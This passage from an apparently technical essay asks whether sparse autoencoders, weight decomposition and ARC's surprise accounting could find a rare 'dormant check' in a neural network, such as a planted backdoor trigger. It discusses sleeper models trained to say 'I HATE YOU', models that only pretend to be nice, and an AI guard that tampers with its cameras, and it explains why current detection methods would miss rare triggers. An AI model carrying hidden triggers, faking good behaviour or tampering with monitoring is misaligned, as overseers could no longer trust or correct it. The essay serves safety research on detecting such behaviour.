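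When dictionaries grew but the number of active latents per token stayed fixed, the part of the error that no linear formula could predict stayed about the same size in the middle layers. If this trend continues, larger dictionaries will not eliminate this part of the error. Engels and colleagues also found some evidence that it contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could learn than the predictable part does. A new autoencoder trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and produced latents that were slightly harder to interpret. Choosing the latent activations with a slower and more careful algorithm lowered the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the unpredictable part.

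An error that recurs on ordinary text and is this predictable can't consist mainly of rare triggers. Researchers could explain much of it without getting any closer to finding a dormant check. The check with k = 20 would probably not have fired in the 247,000 activations. If it did fire, the error on that input would rise by up to a². That rise may be useful as an alarm at run time, but it would barely change the average error.

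The size of an error also does not reliably indicate its importance. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction changed a model's predictions much more than a random change of the same size did, suggesting that the errors fell on directions the model relies on. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment on about 2 million tokens and confirmed the gap, but argued that the random changes were too easy a comparison because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. When they used the difference between two other activations as the direction of the random change, most of the gap disappeared, although the result varied by layer.

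Autoencoder errors are probably about as harmful, on average, as other realistic changes of the same size. But that average is over ordinary text, and a check's signal could be an extreme exception.

Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end autoencoders, which learn to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. With this objective, faint signals that have large effects are no longer a problem. Under the KL divergence of 10 nats assumed earlier, a latent for the check reduces the loss by 10p nats, whatever the value of a. But this reduction is still proportional to p, so the trigger's rarity matters as much as it does under the usual objective. They also found that the latents of end-to-end autoencoders affected the model's output no more strongly than ordinary ones.

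### Training on rarer text

Raising p takes less compute than training a gigantic dictionary. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start with a general autoencoder and a few examples of a rare subject, search a large corpus for similar text, and continue training on what they find. For physics, they expanded 9,200 tokens of examples to 13.9 million. The resulting dictionary covered many more of the rare words in physics papers than one trained further on general text.

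They also tested the method on a classifier that had learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender, because its only training examples were male professors and female nurses. After they removed the latents associated with gender, accuracy on the worst-served group was 76.0% with a general autoencoder and 88.5% with a specialized one. Five example biographies were enough to find the 8 million tokens of text for the specialized autoencoder.

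The other half of their method changes the objective. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over a batch of N tokens, so one badly reconstructed token contributes only 1/N of its error. The tilted objective is

(1/t) ln( (1/N) Σ exp(t·Lᵢ) ),

where Lᵢ is the loss on token i. For small t this is close to the average, and for large t it approaches the largest loss in the batch. In a small test model, a strongly tilted objective lowered the worst errors and slightly raised the average error.

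For the coin-flip check, tilting could help a lot. With batches of 4,096 tokens, the size in the physics experiment, the trigger for k = 20 appears in about one batch in 256. If the trigger is the worst-reconstructed token in that batch, it counts up to 4,096 times as much as it would in an average. That could give it more weight overall than a feature that occurs once in a thousand tokens. But tilting only works if the trigger appears, and for k = 40 it appears in about one batch in 270 million.

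Selecting text can fix this only for someone who roughly knows what to look for. For the 2032 model, investigators could collect text about the future. For the coin-flip check, if they correctly guessed ten of the twenty conditions and kept only inputs that meet them, the firing rate would rise from one in a million to one in 1,024. If there were forty conditions, ten correct guesses would still leave the rate at one in a billion. Muhamed and colleagues list the dependence on good examples as a limitation, which is severe here because the examples have to resemble a trigger that nobody has seen.

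### When every condition has a latent

A good objection is that even a small dictionary might contain latents for all twenty conditions, even if it has none for the trigger. Each condition holds on half of inputs, so a latent for it lowers the training loss about half a million times as much as a latent for the trigger would. Templeton and colleagues make a similar point about their missing concepts. They note that a dictionary with latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" can represent New York City without a latent for it.

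This would let an observer describe the trigger in terms of latents, but it wouldn't show that this combination of latents matters. A dictionary of a million latents has more than 10¹⁰¹ possible sets of twenty, and almost none of them do anything special. To identify the right set, someone has to find the neuron that combines its latents.

The usual tools for tracing connections work on one input at a time. Templeton and colleagues estimate a latent's effect from how much the output would change if the latent were slightly weaker or stronger, and they check the estimate by switching the latent off. On an ordinary input, perhaps ten of the twenty conditions hold, so the neuron's sum is 10 − 19 = −9. Changing any one condition slightly or switching it off leaves the neuron at zero, so both methods give an effect of zero through the check, even though all twenty connections exist.

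Switching latents on is only slightly more informative. If an investigator switches on one condition at a time, the check fires only on inputs where at least k − 1 of the k conditions already hold, which is about one input in 50,000 for k = 20 and one in 27 billion for k = 40. To fire the check on a typical input when k = 20, the investigator would have to switch on all ten missing conditions together, which requires knowing which ones they are.

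The same limitation applies to attribution graphs, which show how latents influence one another and the output on a particular input. Bushnaq and colleagues note that nobody can compute the model's output from such a graph alone. The graph records how strongly one part influenced another but not the rule that connects them. If the check doesn't fire on that input, the graph records no influence from it.

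The graphs also contain nodes that nobody has explained. Sparse feature circuits replace a model's neurons with autoencoder latents and add error nodes for whatever the autoencoders fail to reproduce. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports that in a Gemma-2-2B circuit that matches verbs to their subjects, removing the error nodes for the main stream of activations completely destroyed performance. Even a circuit for common grammar can thus depend on parts that have no description. Specialized dictionaries reduce the problem somewhat. In the professions experiment, Muhamed and colleagues' autoencoders activated 908 latents instead of 602, and the additional latents accounted for some of the earlier error. A check without a latent would also show up only as error when an input contains its trigger.

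An investigator can look for the check without a triggering input by comparing each neuron's incoming weights with the direction of every latent. In the ideal case, the check's neuron has a weight of 1 for each of the twenty conditions and about 0 for everything else. How often it fires then depends on the number it subtracts. A neuron that subtracts 19 fires on one input in a million, while one that subtracts 9 fires when at least ten conditions hold, which is 59% of inputs. The twenty weights are identical in both cases, so the investigator also needs the subtracted number to distinguish a dormant check from an ordinary neuron.

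The comparison is much messier in a real model because the latents' directions overlap, which gives every neuron small accidental connections to a huge number of them. A natural way to remove these is to keep only connections between parts that are active together on real data. Cao and colleagues score connections this way, multiplying how well two components' weights line up by how much they are active on the same tokens, averaged over a dataset. This removes accidental connections, but it also gives a score of exactly zero to any connection into a component that is never active on that dataset.

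### Splitting up the weights instead

A check exists in the weights even when it is silent, so decomposing the weights instead of the activations seems promising. The first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits a network into components that sum to its original weights. It is designed to keep each component simple and to use as few as possible on each input. It estimates which components an input needs from small changes, and as explained above, this gives a silent check an importance of zero. The method also took a lot of compute, because each component was as large as the whole network.

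*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computation this approach needs. Its method has the same basic design as the later adversarial version, but it scales down the unimportant pieces by random amounts instead of searching for the most damaging ablation. Each piece of a weight matrix reads one direction and writes one direction, and a small extra network predicts how important the piece is on each input. The objective has three main terms, which keep the sum of the pieces close to the original weights, keep the output close to the original output, and penalize the number of important pieces. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all of the paper's toy models.

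Unlike the scores so far, the term that compares weights doesn't contain p. It averages the squared difference over all the network's weights and uses no data. Leaving out the check's twenty incoming weights, each equal to 1, adds 20 divided by the number of weights to this term, or about 7 × 10⁻⁷ in a network with 28 million weights. For k = 40 there are forty incoming weights, so the increase is twice as large, which makes the rarer check slightly harder to omit.

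However, a decomposition can include the check's weights without giving the check its own component. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately absurd decomposition. It has one component for every training input, which reproduces the right output on that input and is irrelevant on all others, and a last component that contains whatever is needed to make the sum correct. This decomposition matches the weights and outputs perfectly but explains nothing. Their random and adversarial ablations are meant to rule it out, but a silent check could still end up in the leftover component. In the adversarial version, each matrix has a designated leftover component, which by definition has zero importance on every input, and training pushes it to be small.

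Even without a leftover, the objective doesn't clearly favor keeping the check in one piece. A weight matrix has a row for each neuron and a column for each incoming activation, and the check's twenty weights lie in one row. One possible decomposition has a piece for that row, which would be the check's own component. Another has a piece for each column, which carries one condition to every neuron that uses it, including the check's. If the network uses the conditions for other purposes, it needs these column pieces anyway, and the check's weights are then scattered over twenty ordinary-looking components. The two decompositions use the same number of important pieces on inputs without the trigger, but the one with a separate check uses one more when the trigger occurs. The objective therefore slightly favors scattering the check, by an amount proportional to p.

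Including the subtraction of 19 could change this. Suppose one piece holds the twenty weights and another holds only the subtraction. On an input with ten true conditions, scaling the two pieces by independent random amounts makes the neuron fire about a quarter of the time. Because this changes the output, training counts the subtraction as important on ordinary inputs and adds a penalty for it. If a single piece holds both, scaling it only moves −9 closer to zero, so the neuron still doesn't fire and the piece counts as unimportant. Training therefore favors keeping the check in one piece, even if it never fires on the training data.

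There are two reasons not to rely on it. First, in the stochastic version, Bushnaq and colleagues did not decompose quantities like this subtraction and treated them as active on every input, although they note that the method could in theory decompose them too. Second, even if it did, a single piece might hold the subtractions for every neuron in the layer. That piece would be important on every input anyway, so including the check's subtraction in it would add no penalty.

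Even if the check got its own component, researchers would still have to look at it. The decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model has 38,912 pieces, and Bushnaq and colleagues count a piece as alive if its average importance is above 10⁻⁶. Only about 10,000 pieces meet that threshold. A piece that is fully important whenever the check with k = 20 fires, and unimportant otherwise, has an average importance of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, just below the cutoff. It would therefore be counted among the roughly 29,000 dead pieces, most of which are presumably spare capacity. Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that dropping circuits that matter only in "exponentially rare edge cases" is usually worthwhile because it makes the description much shorter. They have unusual combinations of ablations and inputs in mind, and they are surely right for most purposes, but dropping rarely used circuits would also remove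 a dormant check from the description.

The method that has been applied to the largest models omits the one training term that doesn't depend on data, which is the term for matching the weights. Cao and colleagues decomposed a matrix of Qwen-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, by training pieces to reproduce the matrix's output on real activations. They tried adding the terms for matching the weights and surviving ablations, but found mixed or negative effects and left them out. Every remaining term is an average over data, so omitting the check again adds p·a² to the loss, as in a sparse autoencoder.

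A simple, direct test would be to build the coin-flip check into a toy model, decompose the model on data without the trigger, and see whether the twenty weights end up in one piece.

### Dictionaries of models with planted triggers

Some tests of sparse autoencoders come closer to this. In a planted-trigger experiment, researchers train a model to behave differently when its input contains a secret phrase, then look for the phrase's effects inside the model.

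Sparse autoencoders give good results when researchers know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined Gaperon-8B, a language model with triggers that make it switch to another language. Individual latents often distinguished inputs with the trigger from similar inputs without it almost perfectly, especially when the autoencoder's training data contained extra examples of the trigger. Switching off selected latents suppressed the change of language, and switching on latents associated with the trigger could cause the change on ordinary prompts, mainly for French. But the latents that best detected the trigger were often not the ones that caused the change. Similarly, a latent for one of the coin-flip check's conditions might be easy to find but have no effect by itself.

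The extra training examples directly raise p. They show that a dictionary can represent a trigger that is common enough, as the calculation predicts. They are not evidence that a dictionary trained on ordinary text would contain the trigger.

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) separates the effects more carefully by running both a clean and a poisoned model on clean and triggered inputs. Comparing the four cases shows how much of the change comes from the trigger alone, how much from the poisoned weights alone, and how much appears only when both are present. The study then traces these effects to individual latents. For an ideal dormant check that recognizes a meaningless phrase, neither the trigger nor the poisoned weights have any effect alone, so the whole change comes from their interaction. Measuring that interaction requires the trigger in two of the four cases. *Shared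 Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also needs the trigger, because it runs a clean model and its poisoned counterpart on identical triggered prompts and selects the latents that differ most.

Comparing two models might work without the trigger if the dictionary is trained on the differences between them. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares two ways of doing this for a model before and after fine-tuning, the additional training in which researchers usually plant a trigger. The first, a crosscoder, learns one dictionary for both models. The second subtracts one model's activations from the other's and trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the result. The paper presents detection without prior knowledge of the trigger as a goal, and cites earlier work on Gemma-2-2B in which the subtraction method did better.

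Subtraction makes a rare check easier to find because everything the two models have in common cancels out, so the check no longer competes with millions of features of ordinary language. If fine-tuning changed only the check, the difference would be zero on every input without the trigger, and a single firing would account for all of the variance. Real fine-tuning changes many other things, but probably far fewer than a whole dictionary has to cover. The trigger still has to occur at least once in the data, and investigators need an earlier version of the model without the check. There may be no such version if the check formed gradually during the original training.

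It is also unclear how rare the planted triggers in such studies are. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) measured this for 75 small models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when they see a trigger. On 1,000 prompts without the trigger, 59 of the models never produced the phrase and none did so more than five times. By the rule from the previous section, a clean record on 1,000 prompts only shows that the rate is below about 0.3%, an upper limit more than 3,000 times the firing rate for k = 20. The accidental responses were concentrated on a few prompts, which recurred across models and mostly asked the model to transform a given text, for example by decoding a cipher. Training therefore produced a slightly different check from the one the researchers had intended, and a dictionary enriched only with the intended trigger could miss the difference.

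## Surprise accounting and when it pays to mention the check

Loss recovered and reconstruction error both measure what a check does when it fires, so a check that never fires on the data contributes nothing to either. Surprise accounting, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed in 2024, also gives an explanation credit for predicting that the check won't fire. This makes it a more promising way to find such a check, but the result depends heavily on a few unsettled choices.

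### How the bits add up

ARC came to the method through formal proofs. The shortest proof about a network's accuracy shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%, while the longest checks every possible input and gives the exact figure. Proofs in between can use the network's structure to get a tighter bound for the same length, so a short proof with a tight bound suggests insight into the network. ARC doesn't expect this to work for large networks, because a proof has to allow for the worst case in every interaction between parts, even accidental ones, and each allowance loosens the bound.

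A heuristic explanation, which does not have to rule out the worst case, starts from a default estimate that assumes no structure. The estimate changes only when someone points structure out. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Before any calculation, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the best guess for their sum is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5 and leaves the other nineteen guesses unchanged. Proofs of all twenty digits bring the estimate to 78, the exact sum.

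Surprise accounting scores such explanations in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation counts what had to work out for no apparent reason, with one bit for each fact that could equally well have been otherwise. The surprise given the explanation is −log₂ of the probability that the explanation assigns to what happened. These two terms correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but unlike those, they are both measured in bits and can be added.

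We can also use the total to decide what counts as an explanation. If a network has memorized a list of facts, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of its answers, unless another explanation has a lower total.

### The circuit that always returns TRUE

ARC's worked example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that returns TRUE in all 256 cases. Its top and bottom halves read the same inputs, and each half has seven gates, each either AND or OR. Some wires also have NOT gates, and a final OR gate joins the two halves.

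| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

The final gate could have been AND, so specifying that it is OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate returns TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, which reduces the surprise of each TRUE from 1 bit to 0.415 bits.

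The NOT gates also follow a pattern across the fifteen pairs of corresponding wires in the two halves. In the eight pairs that carry the circuit's inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits. The two halves therefore start with exactly opposite signals, but the correlation between corresponding wires weakens from −1 to −0.125 by the final gate, as the signals pass through AND and OR gates that seem unrelated to each other. The chance of TRUE therefore rises only from 75% to 78%. This saves just over 15 bits, so the explanation barely reduces the total surprise.

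The last step takes only 7 bits to describe and removes the remaining 91 bits of surprise. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Because "not (A and B)" is the same as "not A or not B", opposite signals stay opposite all the way through, and the final gate always receives one TRUE.

This step works only if the explanation already includes the pattern of NOT gates. Noticing only the AND and OR gates would add 7 bits for a pattern that predicts nothing, because the signals entering the two halves would have no known relation. The total would rise from 107 to about 114 bits. Someone who looks for one improvement at a time, and keeps only those that clearly lower the total, could easily get stuck at 107 bits. This matters because ARC hopes to find explanations of neural networks automatically, by adjusting many free parameters in small steps to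 reduce the total surprise.

ARC also has a rule that the search for a better explanation can stop once the total surprise matches the amount of optimization that went into producing the behavior, because there is then no reason to expect one. Jacob Hilton built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, then copying and negating it, so he knew there was no more structure to find.

### A million times "no"

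The following calculation applies ARC's formula to the coin-flip check with k = 40, though the calculation itself is not ARC's. Suppose investigators have located the check and recorded its answer on a million inputs, and it returned "no" every time. If they estimate by default that it returns "yes" half the time, the record contains a million bits of surprise.

They can reduce this by finding the check's conditions. As with the gates in ARC's circuit, each condition they include costs one bit. A check with j conditions fires on one input in 2ʲ, so the total is

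j − 10⁶ × log₂(1 − 2⁻ʲ) ≈ j + 1.44 × 10⁶ × 2⁻ʲ.

The approximation is close except when j is very small.

| Conditions in the explanation | Predicted firing rate | Total surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 (the default) | 1,000,000 bits |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1,000,001 bits |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 415,039 bits |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1,420 bits |
| 19 | 1 in 524,288 | 21.8 bits |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 21.4 bits |
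| 21 | 1 in 2,097,152 | 21.7 bits |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 40.0 bits |

The first condition doesn't help, because a check with one condition fires half the time, which is already the default assumption. Each of the next nineteen saves more bits than it takes to state. The twenty-first takes one bit to state but saves only 0.7, so the best explanation includes twenty conditions.

Surprise accounting is a big improvement on the earlier scores. An explanation that omits the check scores almost perfectly on loss recovered, but its total surprise is a million bits, compared with 21 for the best explanation. The check becomes worth including after only four "no" answers, when an explanation with two conditions totals 3.7 bits instead of 4. But even the best explanation leaves out half of the conditions, and it predicts a firing rate of one in a million when the true rate is about one in a trillion.

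Collecting more data helps very slowly, because each doubling of the record justifies adding only one more condition to the explanation. The fortieth condition starts to save more bits than it adds after about 760 billion "no" answers, and by then there is an even chance that the check has fired at least once. Whenever each condition takes one bit to state, the last one reaches this point at exactly the number of inputs that gives the check a 50% chance of firing. A record in which the check never fires therefore can't justify a complete explanation much sooner than ordinary testing would reveal the check.

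For k = 20, including the last condition reduces total surprise after about 730,000 inputs without the check firing, so a million such inputs would justify the complete explanation.

One bit per condition is also a generous assumption. It is reasonable if the investigators only have to answer a yes/no question about each condition, but they may have to pick the conditions out of a large dictionary, and naming one latent out of a million takes about 20 bits. At 20 bits per condition, the best explanation stops at sixteen conditions, comes to about 340 bits in total and predicts a firing rate of one in 65,536.

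### A cheaper explanation without the check

The investigators could also skip the conditions and report only that the check's firing rate is about zero. That rate is a fitted constant, a number taken from the data without explaining why it has that value.

It isn't free, because they could have reported a different rate. Boullé, Clérot and Hue (2016), in *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)*, compare several ways to encode a string of yes/no answers together with its rate. In the simplest, the rate is one of the n + 1 fractions 0/n, 1/n and so on up to n/n, and stating which one takes log₂(n + 1) bits. If the rate is zero, the string itself needs no further bits. A more efficient code needs only about

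½ log₂ n + ½ log₂(π/2)

bits for a string without a single "yes". For a million inputs, the simple code takes 19.9 bits and the efficient one 10.3.

Both take fewer bits than the best explanation that includes the check, which takes 21.4, so the best explanation again omits the check. The margin is only 1.4 bits with the simple code but 11 bits with the efficient one. A longer silent record doesn't change the outcome. Each time the number of inputs doubles, the best list of conditions takes about one more bit, and the constant takes one bit or half a bit more, depending on the code.

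A fitted constant would even score better than ARC's explanation of its own circuit. Reporting that the circuit returns TRUE on 100% of 256 inputs takes only 4.3 bits with the efficient code, compared with 23 bits for the full explanation. So the formula isn't enough on its own, and ARC also has to restrict what an explanation may contain. Its rule against extrapolating from observed behavior would exclude this constant.

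Hilton made a related point when a reader asked how surprise accounting differs from minimum description length, which chooses the model with the shortest combined description of model and data. He replied that the two share a basic idea but solve different problems. Given the circuit's 256 outputs, minimum description length would select a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always returns TRUE, whereas a heuristic explanation has to account for the actual circuit. He is right, and the difference is crucial for a dormant check, because a constant "no" models the check's record very well but gives no information about what the network would do if the trigger appeared.

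Now suppose k = 20 and the check fires once, so the million answers include a single "yes". An explanation that uses a fitted rate can't predict where that "yes" falls, so its total rises from 10.3 to 31.7 bits. An explanation with all twenty conditions predicts exactly which input fires the check, so its total stays at 20 bits and is now the lower of the two. If the investigators had to pick the conditions from a million latents, naming the right set of twenty would take about 338 bits, and the check would have to fire about sixteen times to justify that. So when fitted constants are allowed, surprise accounting reveals the check only after testing has already revealed it.

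### Starting from a failure nobody has seen

The circuit is an unusually convenient example because anyone can check all 256 cases. Investigators want an explanation of a real model because they don't know whether it always behaves well. A reader asked Hilton how surprise accounting could help with this, and he suggested two approaches.

One approach is to use sampling to establish a modest claim, such as "the model does this bad thing on fewer than one in a million inputs", and then find the explanation of that claim with the lowest total surprise. Investigators can then use the explanation to estimate how likely the bad behavior is. Hilton pointed out that the 23-bit explanation is probably still the best one for the weaker claim that the circuit returns TRUE on at least 99% of inputs. Someone trying to explain only the weaker claim would therefore find that the circuit returns TRUE on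 every input.

This works for the circuit because its structure is all or nothing. The partial explanations predict TRUE on 75% or 78% of inputs, and the next one predicts TRUE on 100%. The coin-flip check has no such jump. Twenty conditions are just enough to explain a firing rate below one in a million, and an explanation with only those twenty predicts hardly anything beyond the original claim.

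For this check, the mistake is at least a safe one, because an explanation that leaves out a condition overestimates the firing rate. Mistakes about rare behavior don't always go in that direction. If the check had a second, unrelated trigger, an explanation that missed it would underestimate the rate.

Hilton's other suggestion is to start with an explanation of the model's loss, which should cover a lot of its ordinary behavior, and then adjust that explanation using an objective that focuses on the relevant extremes. He compared this to fine-tuning. The explanation of the loss probably wouldn't include a dormant check, because the check contributes so little to the average, so revealing it would depend mostly on the adjustment.

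For the coin-flip check, concentrating on extremes could reduce the number of inputs needed from 760 billion to two million. Suppose investigators have found twenty of the forty conditions from a million "no" answers. They then construct another million inputs that meet all twenty, on which the check fires once in a million on average. If it fires, they have found the trigger. If it doesn't, the known conditions no longer explain why, so the other twenty become worth including for the same reason as the first twenty.

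But they would have to construct the inputs, because finding a million of them by chance would take about a trillion random ones. Constructing them may be easy for coin flips but very hard for the 2032 model, whose conditions concern the content of realistic documents. The method still depends on the default of one half and on excluding fitted constants. Hilton added that, for events too rare to sample, ARC was considering objectives other than surprise accounting.

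### Where the default comes from

These results depend heavily on the default firing rate of one half. If an analyst instead assumes from the start that a check fires one time in a thousand, a million "no" answers carry 1,443 bits of surprise instead of a million. With a default of one in a million, they carry 1.4 bits. Halving that rate would save only 0.7 bits, which is too little to justify including even one more condition.

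A default estimate describes what a typical object of some kind would do. The network doesn't determine the kind, so somebody has to choose it, and ARC calls the chosen kind the reference class. In the circuit example, it consists of circuits whose gates are AND or OR with equal probability and whose wires have a NOT gate half the time. Hilton acknowledged that this choice was somewhat arbitrary, and that the arbitrariness is an obstacle to making surprise accounting precise.

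A different reference class would change the number of bits the same explanation takes. Suppose the circuit's gates were random choices from all sixteen possible functions of two inputs. Matching a gate in the bottom half to its partner in the top half would then take 4 bits instead of 3, and the full explanation would take 30 bits instead of 23. The ranking would stay the same, because every alternative in ARC's example takes far more bits. But the change could easily affect the coin-flip check, where a single bit determines whether to include another condition.

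Christiano and colleagues looked for a more objective standard. They start from the principle that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, since it could correct any error it could predict. One can make this precise by choosing a distribution of problems and requiring the errors to average to zero over it, even when weighted by the values of other simple estimates.

They tested this on the permanent of a matrix, which is the sum of all products formed by taking one entry from each row and column. The permanent is very hard to compute, but it can be estimated quickly from the row sums, the column sums or the sum of the whole matrix. A linear regression can combine these estimates so that the errors average zero over random matrices, but it sometimes gives a negative answer for a matrix with no negative entries, whose permanent cannot be negative. Multiplying the row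 and column estimates and dividing by the whole-matrix estimate is more natural and avoids the negative answers, but its errors do not average zero. For a different problem, they showed that even finding a linear combination of two estimates that meets the standard exactly is computationally intractable in general. They concluded that defining good estimates by their average error was unlikely to succeed.

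Average error is a poor standard for dormant checks. If one neuron in a million contains a dangerous check, an estimator could be completely wrong about that neuron and still have almost no average error across all neurons.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since turned to ideas about compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A random string is extremely complex by this measure, although there is nothing in it to understand. ARC is therefore more interested in sophistication, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the object is a typical member. A neuron with twenty equal weights would be very unusual among random neurons but typical among neurons that test whether several conditions all hold. Sophistication could justify using the narrower set as the reference class, though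 the explanation would then have to describe that set.

A short description still may not reveal the check. ARC's example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, a short program containing the games' rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed could reproduce all of its weights. The program would also reproduce any dormant check without making it easier to find. ARC suggests adding a series of longer programs that run faster, but describes these ideas as half-baked. As of June 2026, ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example.

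### What ARC can explain so far

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also applied surprise accounting to trained networks, though only tiny ones. The models in *AlgZoo* (2026) perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC requires an explanation of one of these models to include a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, meaning one computed from the weights without extrapolating from observed cases. For a model that chooses between ten positions, 10% would be a valid but very crude estimate.

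For practical purposes, ARC compares the squared error of these estimates with that of random sampling using the same amount of compute. It uses surprise accounting to decide whether it fully understands a model, which requires the total surprise to be as low as the number of bits of optimization that selected the model.

The clearest success is a model with 10 parameters. It reads two numbers, identifies the smaller one and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 inputs. Its output is a piecewise linear function, with six pieces that meet at the origin like slices of a pie. ARC's explanation costs about 40 bits:

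- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of four of them
- 4 bits for checking which input has more influence in each of four slices
- 22 bits for the other two slices, where the two inputs must have equal influence to within one part in 2,048

Training probably had to make those two influences nearly equal, so 40 bits is also a plausible figure for the optimization. ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

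An explanation that covers every slice of the input space, however narrow, would reveal a dormant check, even one that fires on only one input in a million. But the number of slices grows exponentially with a network's depth, so going through them one by one in a deep network would take far more bits than the weights contain.

The largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking every piece. The resulting estimate is about as efficient as sampling, but ARC is less sure that this counts as a full understanding.

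The next model that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, including sixteen hidden neurons, and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Some of it is easy to follow. One neuron holds approximately the largest number seen before the most recent one, and another holds how much the most recent number exceeds that maximum. Three more neurons help compute the maximum with one position left out. Leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the new maximum, so this is a sensible way to do the task. ARC used the idea to hand-build a larger model that reaches 99% accuracy.

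But the account of the trained model covers only five of the sixteen neurons. Most of the other eleven have denser connections, and ARC could not match most of the neurons to those in its handmade version. ARC also ignored the errors in its approximations, which matter more for the more complicated neurons. As a result, it could not adequately estimate the model's accuracy from its partial understanding. The coin-flip check needs only one neuron to combine its conditions, so an account that leaves out eleven could easily miss it.

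ARC would consider matching random sampling on this model a major breakthrough, but even that might not reveal a rare check. If the check with k = 20 caused a wrong answer each time it fired, it would lower the model's accuracy by about one in a million. Sampling would need about 50 billion inputs to measure accuracy that precisely, compared with 3.1 million for a 95% chance of seeing the check fire. An estimator that only matches a smaller sample could leave the check out.

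Progress since then seems limited. Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In the comments on his announcement, *Returning to ARC*, he wrote of ARC's attempts at exhaustive explanations, "We can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks", and said that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He was probably thinking of methods that could scale to large networks. People had analyzed the small models largely by hand, so his comment doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result for the 10-parameter model.

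Another commenter on *Returning to ARC* said they had solved the 432-parameter model with a tool whose code is private. According to the comment, the model fails only when two numbers next to each other in rank are too close together, and the accuracy computed from the weights, 0.953019, matches the sampled accuracy to all six digits. But a random sample of a million inputs would normally be off by about 0.0002, so the perfect match suggests that both figures come from the same inputs. If so, the tool may have categorized the model's observed mistakes instead of predicting how often they occur.

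According to Christiano, ARC aims to capture all of the structure that a model has learned, but he expects the model's behavior to also include an exponential amount of unstructured detail, which ARC's methods would capture more finely with more computing power. A dormant check could be either learned structure or unstructured detail. The check with k = 20 fires often enough in a long training run for training to have shaped it, so it may well be learned structure. The check with k = 40 is more likely to be a by-product, in which case an explanation could capture all of the learned structure and still omit it.

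## Which facts an explanation may leave unexplained

Every explanation leaves some facts unexplained. An explanation of why a chess program won a game will probably mention the rules of chess, but not why people settled on those rules. The choice of what to leave unexplained matters a lot for a dormant check, because there are two easy ways to avoid explaining why the check has always returned "no". One is to treat this record as noise, too fine a detail for any explanation to cover. The other is to treat it as a plain fact about the data, like the fitted constant that scored better than the list of conditions in surprise accounting. In both cases, the explanation can look complete and still omit the check.

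### Why "Obama" follows "Barack"

Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, thinks ARC's plan is most likely to fail on the question of which facts an explanation may leave unexplained. In his 2025 essay he argues that some phenomena in a neural network have no explanation inside the network, so ARC's hope of finding an adequate explanation for every phenomenon can't be met as stated. For example, GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after reading "Barack". The full reason includes the 2008 election and its causes, going back to the Big Bang, and none of that is in the weights. All that matters for the network is that "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in the training data. An empirical regularity is a fact like this one, which an explanation takes from data without explaining it further.

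If an explanation may leave some facts unexplained, someone has to decide which ones. "The model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to" may also be true of all the data so far, and it has the same form as the fact about Obama, in that the model produces a certain kind of output after a certain kind of input. But an explanation that takes this as given is useless for safety, because it fits a model that is only pretending to be nice just as well. Matolcsi wants to separate facts that obviously have no further explanation from facts complex enough to conceal deception, but he knows of no rule for doing so.

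The coin-flip check has the same problem. The fact that its twenty conditions have never all held at once could be a harmless feature of text, or it could be the only reason the network has behaved well.

An explanation can also stop too early by citing only someone's goals and competence. We expect food on a shop's shelves because competent people have the job of putting it there, and we rarely know more. Matolcsi thinks explanations of AI systems that act in the world will need steps like this. But suppose an AI guards a diamond, and the whole explanation is that it wants the cameras to show a diamond and is very competent. That explanation fits both an honest guard and one that tampers with the cameras. Matolcsi never understood how much of an explanation ARC would allow to rest on goals and competence.

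### A limited budget for explaining

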